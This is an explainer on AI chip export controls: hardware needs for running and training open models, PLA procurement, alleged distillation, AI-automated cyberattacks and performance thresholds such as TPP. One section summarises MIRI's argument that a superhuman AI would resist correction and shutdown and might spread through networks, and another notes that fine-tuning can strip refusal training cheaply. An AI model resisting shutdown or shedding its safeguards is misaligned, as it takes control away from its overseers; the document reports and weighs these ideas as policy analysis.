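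Moonshot AI's own figures for Kimi K3 are 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active. At 0.54 bytes per parameter:

- storage for the whole model = 2.8 trillion × 0.54 bytes = about 1,510 GB
- data to read for each token = 104 billion × 0.54 bytes = about 56 GB

GLM-5.2 is much easier to fit in memory. Osman gives its size as 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active, so it needs about 400 GB. The table shows how many machines are needed just to hold each model, with little or no memory left for conversations.

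| Machine | Memory | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 13 | 48 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 5 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 3 | 11 |
| Mac Studio | 256 GB | 2 | 6 |

According to Osman, GLM-5.2 can run on Nvidia's DGX Station, a workstation that fits under a desk, or on a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. The eight cards alone would cost $128,000 at the August 2026 price. Two Mac Studios with 256 GB each cost 22,000 Australian dollars in April 2026, according to *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200*. They would run the model more slowly, partly because of the cable between them, but a small firm or a keen individual could afford them.

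### Running one copy

To run one copy of a model, a person needs enough memory to hold it and enough memory bandwidth to generate text at a tolerable speed. Qwen 3.6 27B takes about 15 GB at 4 bits, so an RTX 5090 could in theory produce about 120 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, which tested a later model of the same size, found that software was a severe bottleneck. Still, even the laptop's 22 tokens a second is faster than most people read, and small models are good enough for many everyday questions. According to *intelligence per watt*, an investor's summary of research on local AI, local models handled 71.3% of queries as well as cloud models did in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023.

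### Running thousands of copies

A company serving thousands of customers, or a group that wants to run thousands of AI agents at once, needs many chips. Each agent generates its own tokens and needs its own record of what it has read and written. Osman estimates that eight RTX 3090s, Nvidia's top gaming cards of 2020, can run about 15 agents in parallel with a 27-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 10,000 agents would need more than 5,000 cards.

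Fewer data-centre chips can do the same work because they process many agents' tokens each time they read the parameters, but memory still limits them. If every agent keeps a 16 GB record, 10,000 agents need 160 terabytes, which is the memory of more than 1,100 H200s. Newer models compress their records, so the number of chips needed could be much lower, but it would still be far more than a private owner has.

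### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to teach it a specialism or change its behaviour. Full fine-tuning needs only modest computation but a lot of memory. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum at 12 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its proposed change and eight for two running averages. The more common figure of 16 bytes includes a second, more precise copy of the parameter.

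MegaTrain gets around the GPU's memory limits by keeping all of this in main memory. The software sends one layer's parameters to the GPU, which processes the training text through that layer while the next layer's parameters arrive. The software then clears the first layer from the GPU to make room. On the way back through the network, it sends the layers again, and the GPU calculates how each parameter should change and returns the results. The computer's main processor then updates the parameters. Speed fell by 31% when the researchers stopped loading the next layer during the calculation.

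Constantly loading layers onto the GPU makes a chatbot very slow, but it slows training much less because the GPU can process a large batch of text each time it loads a layer. MegaTrain handled about 25,000 tokens per batch on an RTX 3090.

Yuan and colleagues used their system, MegaTrain, to train a 120-billion-parameter model on one H200 with 1.5 terabytes of main memory. The model barely fits, since it takes 1.44 terabytes at 12 bytes per parameter. On another data-centre chip, MegaTrain trained a 14-billion-parameter model 1.84 times as fast as ZeRO-3 Offload, an established method that also uses main memory. On an RTX 3090, MegaTrain trained a model of the same size at 341 tokens a second using 104 GB of main memory, while ZeRO-3 Offload ran out of memory.

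Fine-tuning on ten million tokens takes about eight hours at 341 tokens a second, and can be enough to change a model substantially. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need far less memory. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the parameters can often do this easily.

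### Training from scratch

Yuan and colleagues designed MegaTrain for fine-tuning, and training a large model from scratch on one card is still impractical. The 14-billion-parameter model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, originally took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. The RTX 3090 averaged 30 trillion operations per second, so it would need about 1,700 years to repeat that training. A faster card would shorten this, but a current frontier model needs far more arithmetic than Qwen2.5-14B did. Finishing in a reasonable time takes many chips with fast links between them.

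### What chip limits can do once a model is public

Nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are public, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. A ban on selling new GPUs would leave existing cards working, and those cards become more useful as models improve. Osman once used eight RTX 3090s to load Llama 2 70B and now runs a better model on one.

This matters most for abilities that are dangerous in a single copy. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, still rated GLM-5.2 as significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to fix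 their systems before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. Restricting gaming cards after a release would do little to extend that time, because many people already own machines that can run the model.

Chip limits can still restrict how many copies of a model run and how fast. An owner with two Mac Studios can keep one copy of GLM-5.2 attacking a single target all day. Attacking thousands of targets at once would take hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and a government can restrict purchases on that scale even when the model is free to download.

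## The national security case for controlling access

Governments can restrict purchases on that scale because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the argument that later proposals build on, and also raised the idea of a global chip registry.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

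The paper rates the inputs an AI developer needs (computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people) on four properties: whether outsiders can detect the input, whether its holder can keep others from using it, whether anyone can measure it, and how few suppliers provide it. Computing power rates high on all four, and no other input rates high on any. Gaming cards rate lower than data-centre chips.

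Large data centres are easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Satellite images reveal most buildings of that size, though not what the computers inside are doing. A hundred RTX 5090s, by contrast, draw about 58 kilowatts, roughly as much as 50 American homes, and would attract no attention in a small warehouse.

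The main difference between chips and software is that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Nobody can copy a chip that way. A cloud company, which keeps its chips, can cut off a customer at once. A shop can refuse to sell a gaming card, but after the sale the buyer controls it, and the buyer might be the person a regulator wants to exclude.

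A single gaming card's speed and memory are as easy to determine as those of other AI chips, because the specifications list them. Counting how many gaming cards a person owns is much harder, because people resell them privately and sometimes modify them.

A few companies dominate the supply of both AI chips and consumer hardware. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. Nvidia designs most data-centre GPUs and the leading gaming cards. A rule applied at the factory could therefore reach consumer hardware, while any later rule would have to cover thousands of shops and millions of owners.

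Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware from controls as far as possible. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. This weakens the claim that restricting AI chips means restricting computers in general, although they warn that the two may become harder to separate.

### Denying chips to a rival

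American policy aims to protect the country's lead in computing power. The White House's summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." TimesLIVE (2025) reported that the plan recommends selling American AI to allies while continuing to deny advanced chips to adversaries. The American Action Forum, a think tank, gives the usual reason for such controls, which is that access to computing power largely determines how fast a country's AI can advance, and AI increasingly shapes military and cyber capabilities.

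The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) seeks to deny rivals chips but not open-weight models. It says these models have "geostrategic value" and calls for the government to support them, although a rival can download them too. The two policies are compatible only if the important advantage lies in having more chips, to train the next model and to run many copies of the current one.

Procurement documents provide the most direct evidence that the Chinese military wants American chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology drew on thousands of AI-related documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen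 Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In July 2024 a unit sought 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

The PLA also uses American chips indirectly, through models that Chinese companies trained on them. One unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Another wanted a simulated network for cyber training that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of a House committee on China, alleged that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models the military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*).

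Other investigators have found similar demand. The business-intelligence company Wirescreen traced PLA attempts to get A100s, H100s and related chips between 2019 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. In a review carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters examined patents, papers and procurement records and found the PLA and its affiliates using and seeking Nvidia chips. Reuters could not establish whether all the products described had been built.

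The American nonprofit C4ADS found in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) that Chinese universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. In one tender, Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a ship-design institute belonging to a state defence manufacturer, sought two data-centre GPUs and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. It said they were for controlling a container terminal remotely. The university had not yet awarded the contract, so the tender shows only what it wanted to buy.

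The documents show that some Chinese military units want American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the military "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. But a published request does not prove the chips arrived, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of use. Many of the documents also require Chinese technology, and Reuters found PLA affiliates using Huawei chips, as Taipei Times (2025) reported.

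The known quantities of chips are small. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to use them with models of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model takes about 35 GB, so two RTX 5090s could hold it. Export rules are unlikely to prevent an army from getting two gaming cards, but they might still limit how good a model China's companies can train and how many copies the state can run. McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial laboratories build China's best models and the PLA adopts them, so slowing the laboratories should slow the military.

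It is hard to establish how much the controls have slowed those laboratories, because nobody can observe the same companies with free access to chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That is good evidence that the controls hindered DeepSeek, since he had little reason to make American policy look effective. Still, the best Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models by only about three months to a year. Without the controls, they might have caught up, or they might be about as far behind as they are now.

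### Distillation

Distillation may also partly explain the short lag. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

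The companies allegedly gathered billions of tokens through millions of requests. They reached the models through resellers called "transfer stations", which get around American companies' geographic restrictions and make users hard to trace. They also bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. Some requests collected the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, which gives the new model more to learn from.

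Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek later released new versions of both models, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The broad accusation does not depend on these dates, but the advisory is weak evidence of how much any particular model gained from distillation.

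If the accusation is right, it is the most serious objection to denial, because an American data centre does the expensive work and only text crosses the border. The extra training is cheap. Suppose a company trains a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers:

- distillation training = 6 × 49 billion × 10 billion = about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP
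- DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run = about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The distillation step uses about 1/3,300 as much computation as the main run. A chip limit strict enough to prevent it would also prevent much ordinary research.

But the same figures show that the company still needs the main training run, because a model has to be large and well trained before it can learn much from a few billion tokens of expert answers. Distillation saves a follower research and failed experiments, and probably helps it stay close to the leader. It does not supply the chips needed to serve millions of users or run thousands of military agents. Denying China chips can still be worthwhile to limit those uses, provided the controls do not speed up China's own chip industry enough to cancel the benefit.

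The agencies advise American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence about them. None of these three recommendations involves chips.

### Keeping AI from attackers

Criminals and hostile states can use AI to attack computer systems, and the evidence that they were doing so became much stronger in autumn 2026. On 3 November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were still predicting a surge in attacks. Software companies were fixing unusually large numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven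 attacks*).

The attackers use software made for authorised security testing, which connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools. The model chooses a step, such as trying a password. The software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. The NCSC said these systems work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

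The FBI then published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) on 5 December. The title uses "super intelligence" because President Trump ordered agencies to use that term for AI. The FBI said attackers had been running AI-automated campaigns worldwide since at least October against government, law enforcement and several kinds of critical infrastructure. It listed typical signs of these attacks, including very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and use of newly discovered passwords. Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named no culprits and that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

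Rules on chip sales do little to stop these attacks, even though every one of them needs a chip somewhere to run the model. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send requests to a model over the internet. An attacker who buys resold access needs only an ordinary computer, because the AI company's data centre runs the model. An attacker with an open model needs one suitable graphics card, or an account with a company that hosts the model.

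The resellers seem similar to the transfer stations in the distillation advisory. Whether or not they are the same businesses, stricter checks on who buys access to models would help with both problems without requiring anyone to register a graphics card.

Sastry and colleagues concede most of this objection. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

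Hardware controls could help more before a model with new hacking abilities becomes public. If restricting large clusters delays the laboratories that publish such models, defenders get more time to fix their systems. As with denying chips to a rival, it is uncertain whether having fewer chips would slow development.

Better security is the cheaper remedy. The NCSC said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy enough to detect easily, though future tools may be stealthier. But David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature.

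### Stopping systems that nobody can control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants to limit computing power for American companies as much as for Chinese ones. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue for this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Developers do not write goals into a model. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the model's outputs score well, and many different goals could lead to the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect an AI far more capable than people to have aims that its developers did not choose. They think it would have a reason to resist correction, because a shutdown or further training would interfere with almost any aim, and that it would be better than its developers at planning, hacking and persuasion. They think humanity would lose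 such a conflict and get no second attempt, so nobody should build such a system with anything like current methods.

Chips matter to this argument because controlling them lets regulators intervene before the system exists. Sastry and colleagues, whose paper treats loss of control as one risk among several, explain why rules on the use of finished models would come too late. A dangerous model could cause harm while its developer was still testing it privately, and one with strong hacking skills might spread itself through networks like a computer worm. Regulators also cannot find every copy of a model, because running a copy takes few chips, whereas training a frontier model takes a large and visible cluster.

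This aim needs far stricter enforcement than denial does. If MIRI is right, one hidden project anywhere could cause disaster, and a race between two countries makes disaster more likely. MIRI has therefore drafted an international agreement that would bind rival powers alike.

Critics can reasonably object that the danger is unproven and that the remedy has known drawbacks. No one has observed a system like the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so their argument rests on reasoning about future machines, and many AI researchers consider the outcome unlikely. An authority that could stop any large training run in the world would hold enormous power. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies might capture such an authority and that governments might use it to suppress dissent. They would use the most drastic measures, such as requiring several parties to approve each large training run, only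 in extreme circumstances.

The strength of the case therefore depends mostly on how likely a reader thinks loss of control is. Even a modest probability of human extinction could justify controls on a few hundred data centres. Only a much higher probability, or much better evidence, could justify monitoring ordinary computers.

### Which arguments reach consumer devices

The aim of keeping AI chips from a rival mainly supports controls on data-centre chips. It also gives some reason to restrict exports of the fastest gaming cards, since operators put them into servers and at least one Chinese university with defence links has sought them. It gives no reason to limit how many cards an American may own, except when someone buys in bulk to resell abroad.

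For now, the risk of losing control of AI is also a reason to regulate data centres rather than personal computers. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold would take about 480,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards, far more than any hobbyist has. But MIRI wants to stop AI from reaching a certain level of capability, and the computing power needed for any given level falls as methods improve. If it fell to a third each year, a training run that now occupies 145,000 RTX 5090s for 100 days would need only about 145 of them after a little over six years, which a small business or a group of enthusiasts could own. Sastry and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that they knew of no fundamental obstacle to training a model on many linked gaming cards.

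Preventing misuse by individuals is the only one of the three aims that would require controls on ordinary consumer devices today. A government would have to cover every machine that can run a capable open model, including many gaming cards and high-memory Macs, and find a way to deal with the ones people already own. These controls would be very intrusive but offer very little protection, because attackers could still rent a server or buy resold access.

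Specialised biological models are harder to control by restricting chips, because a dangerous one might need far less training than a chatbot. Biden's order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. About 145 RTX 5090s could do that much arithmetic in 100 days if the links between them were fast enough, and at $7,000 each they would cost about $1 million. A rule on bulk purchases might catch a buyer of 145 cards without requiring everyone who buys a single card to register.

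## Which chips need a licence: performance thresholds and the consumer exemption

Rules on bulk purchases and exports both need to define which cards they cover. Officials usually score each computer's speed and set a threshold. Ordinary computers keep getting faster, so a threshold meant for supercomputers eventually covers machines sold in shops.

### Two early cases

In the 1990s the United States measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials counted a 64-bit operation in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds of one. From 1996 the licensing thresholds depended on the destination and the buyer. For about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer, or above 7,000 to a civilian one. From 1998 they also had to notify the government before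 selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries.

Apple passed the lower limit with a desktop computer, the fastest Power Mac G4 it announced in August 1999. It could in theory perform four billion 32-bit operations a second. Counting each as two-thirds of an operation gives roughly 2,700 MTOPS, though the official formula was more complicated. Apple made a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer and a narrator said the US government had classified it as a weapon. This was an exaggeration, since a buyer in Paris needed no licence and a civilian in China could usually buy the computer after Apple had given notice.

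President Clinton had already announced that the limit would rise from 2,000 MTOPS to 6,500, and the change took effect in early 2000. By 2002 the limit was 190,000, nearly a hundred times the 1999 figure. The main justification for the increases was that governments could not control machines that companies sold by the million. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a score that counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more.

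Japan had a similar problem with a games console. Sony released the PlayStation 2 there in March 2000, and within weeks the trade ministry had placed it under export control, concerned that its fast image processing could help guide missiles. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen's worth abroad needed permission. The console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one without permission but needed it for two. Sony still began selling the console in the United States that October, and eventually shipped more than 150 million worldwide.

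### Total processing performance

A score based on 64-bit arithmetic says little about an AI chip, because neural networks mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The current American score is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

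The 2 is there because chip makers count each multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the speed on a data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's score roughly the same in every format.

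For Nvidia's H100, the calculation is simple:

- H100 = 990 × 16 = about 15,840 TPP

Gaming cards need more care because Nvidia publishes several speeds for each one. The exporter must use whichever format gives the highest score, and must ignore any speed that assumes the chip can skip zeros. The most commonly quoted 16-bit speed for the RTX 5090 is 209.5 trillion operations per second, which would give only 3,352 TPP. But that is the speed when the card adds up its results in 32-bit form. When it adds them up in 16-bit form it runs twice as fast, and this is the speed that counts:

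- RTX 4090 = 330.3 × 16 = about 5,285 TPP
- RTX 5090 = 419 × 16 = about 6,704 TPP

As a check, the RTX 5090's advertised 4-bit speed is 3,352 trillion operations per second, which includes skipped zeros. Without them, the speed is 1,676 trillion, and multiplying by the 4-bit length gives 6,704.

The October 2023 rule set the main licensing threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that, and both gaming cards also exceed the threshold.

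### Performance density

A limit on each chip's score has an obvious loophole. Suppose a company cut the H100 design into four equal chips. Each would score about 3,960, under the line, and a customer could buy four times as many. The bureau closed this loophole for data-centre chips with a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only parts of the chip made with modern, non-flat transistors count towards the area. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.5. A quarter-size version would have a quarter of the score, so its density would be the same.

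For data-centre chips, the 2023 rule has a stricter and a looser category:

- The stricter category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The looser category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A company can still lower a chip's density by spreading the same circuits over a larger area, but larger chips cost more to make.

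### Designed or marketed for data centres

Most gaming cards are exempt from these limits because the 2023 rule excludes any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and scores below 4,800. The bureau did not want to control more and more ordinary products as they became faster.

The RTX 5080 scores about 3,600, with a density of about 9.5. Because it is sold as a gaming card, it needs no licence under these limits, even for China. If Nvidia sold the same chip for servers, it would fall into the stricter category.

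The test depends on how the seller designs and advertises a chip, so gaming cards keep their classification even if a customer puts a thousand of them into a server hall. The test is also vague, and in the same rule the bureau asked the public how to define the exempt chips more precisely.

A later rule made it harder for Chinese designers to order AI chips from foreign factories under a harmless description. Factories that make or package certain advanced chips must now presume that they are exporting data-centre chips in the stricter category, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. A factory needs grounds to overcome that presumption, and the designer's word alone may not be enough.

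### The exception for fast gaming cards

Exporters need a licence to send gaming cards at or above 4,800 TPP to China, unless they can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). Data-centre chips in the looser category can also qualify for the exception.

To use NAC for exports to China, the exporter must have a written purchase order and notify the bureau before the first shipment. The bureau and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale. If they do not object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship. Otherwise it has to apply for an ordinary licence, which the bureau would normally refuse under the 2023 rule. Military buyers cannot receive chips under the exception.

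The consumer exemption is automatic for chips below the 4,800 performance threshold, but the government can refuse individual sales of chips above it. *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* describes a separate exception that the bureau has since created for destinations that do not require notice.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned products to stay just within the limits. The first American rule on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so the company cut its link speed to 400 GB per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips the 2022 rule did not cover could be nearly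 as good for training AI models as those it did, and dropped the link-speed condition in 2023. The change also extended the controls to the RTX 4090, whose slow links had kept it outside the first rule.

Nvidia then started reducing its chips' arithmetic speed. The RTX 4090 D has about 11% fewer active cores than the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 D, released in early 2025, kept the original's cores and memory, but Nvidia cut its AI arithmetic speed by 29%. The table gives scores calculated from Nvidia's published speeds and chip sizes.

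| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Density | Position under the October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 15,840 | 19.5 | Needs a licence |
| H20 | Data centres in China | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 5,285 | 8.7 | Needs a licence or the NAC exception |
| RTX 4090 D | Games in China | 4,708 | 7.7 | Outside |
| RTX 5090 | Games | 6,704 | 8.9 | Needs a licence or the NAC exception |
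| RTX 5090 D | Games in China | 4,750 | 6.3 | Outside |
| RTX 5080 | Games | 3,602 | 9.5 | Outside |

The two reduced gaming cards reach 98% and 99% of the 4,800 limit. The H20 is just as close to the 2,400 limit for data-centre chips.

The H20 also showed a weakness in the score, which doesn't count memory speed. The chip has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory at 4,000 GB per second, compared with the H100's 3,350, so it can be better at generating text for one user. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds, but it allowed licensed sales to resume that summer.

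The reported limit on memory bandwidth, 1,400 GB per second, explains the design of Nvidia's next gaming card, the RTX 5090 D v2. The earlier RTX 5090 D reads memory at 1,792 GB per second. For the v2, Nvidia removed a quarter of the memory, which also cut the bandwidth by a quarter, to 1,344 GB per second, under the limit.

Meeting American rules has not guaranteed that a card will be available in China. After reports that Chinese customs had blocked the v2, the Chinese card maker Colorful denied that there had ever been a ban (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). By November, compliant Nvidia cards were running short there, according to Downing (2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

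### Why keep a vague test?

The reduced cards help explain why IAPS recommended keeping the data-centre test for now. A purely technical definition gives chip designers fixed criteria to design around, and IAPS knew of no proposed definition that would prevent this. The data-centre test leaves the government more room for judgement because it considers what a chip is for. IAPS would still like a technical test to replace it eventually.

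Companies can also exploit the vague test by selling a capable AI chip as a gaming card. IAPS thought chip makers had a commercial reason not to, since good cheap gaming cards would take sales from their expensive data-centre products. But it warned that this could reverse if gaming cards became the only products they could sell in China. It proposed that the bureau refuse the NAC exception for any future gaming card well suited to large AI workloads, and for any buyer on a government restricted list. The bureau would also require exporters to investigate their customers.

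This seems a reasonable compromise for the fastest cards, because the government can already refuse those sales. It does not cover cards just under 4,800, which a buyer can get in bulk.

In 2023 the bureau suggested a different technical test and asked for proposals. A manufacturer might group up to 256 AI chips that exchange data quickly with each other, but cap their connection to anything outside the group at 1 GB per second, a small fraction of what an RTX 5090's ordinary connection carries. Such a group could do small or medium training runs, but joining hundreds of groups to train a frontier model would be very slow. The government could then exempt these chips regardless of their speed. This would be a better way to limit large training runs than a speed limit, but it would do little to stop someone from running thousands of separate copies of a finished model.

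### The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025 American senators proposed much wider limits in the GAIN AI Act, which they attached to a defence bill. Its main purpose was to make chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them, even to allies. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reported that a chip would count as advanced if it met any one of these conditions:

- a TPP of 2,400 or more
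- a performance density above 3.2
- memory bandwidth above 1,400 GB per second
- link bandwidth above 1,100 GB per second
- memory and link bandwidth above 1,700 GB per second combined

Chips scoring 4,800 or more could not be exported to any country. The memory limit would have covered the H20, despite its low arithmetic score, and the density limit would have covered Nvidia's L2, a small data-centre card.

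These limits would have closed the gaps that Nvidia had used, but they could also have covered many ordinary products. Tom's Hardware mentions no exemption for gaming cards. Without one, the RTX 5090 could not have left the United States, and the RTX 5080 and the RTX 5060, which launched at $299, would both have counted as advanced. The RTX 5060's TPP is only about 1,230, but its chip is so small that its density is nearly 7. The 2023 rule avoids this problem for small chips by applying density limits only at 1,600 TPP and above.

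Nvidia objected that its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". Congress left the proposal out of the final defence bill that December.

### The January 2026 rule

The Trump administration made it possible to export faster chips. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, JD Supra reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January.

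The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that the bureau named, is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, but if they meet several conditions, the bureau now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse.

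Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale there.

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use or weapons programmes, and obtain a description of how the Chinese buyer screens its customers. It must also give the bureau a list of planned remote users who are from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent companies are. A cloud provider may not pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to users not named in the application, unless the bureau agrees. The exporter must describe the physical security at the chips' destination.

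Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the licence application. It checks total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and the amount of memory packaged with the chip. The laboratory can test a sample it chooses. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the companies involved.

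The testing should work well against a company that declares one chip and ships a faster one. It cannot establish who will use the chip a year later. The bureau relies mainly on information from the buyer for that, which is harder to check.

The supply limit may also allow China a lot of computing power. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, up to half a million more could go to China. About 31,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, compared with 145,000 RTX 5090s at the same efficiency. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, argued in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". That may be true, but the sales would still work against a policy of denying computing power to a rival.

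An RTX 5090 is also within the limits of the January rule, but the rule's conditions suit a data centre with named customers much better than a distributor selling to thousands of gamers.

### The position in December 2026

The 4,800 threshold and the data-centre test both appear to remain in force. CustomsMobile's *Part 740—License Exceptions* still listed the NAC exception in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the main changes in the bureau's November rule on remote access and mentions no change to either. It does report that factories now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that they are exporting data-centre chips.

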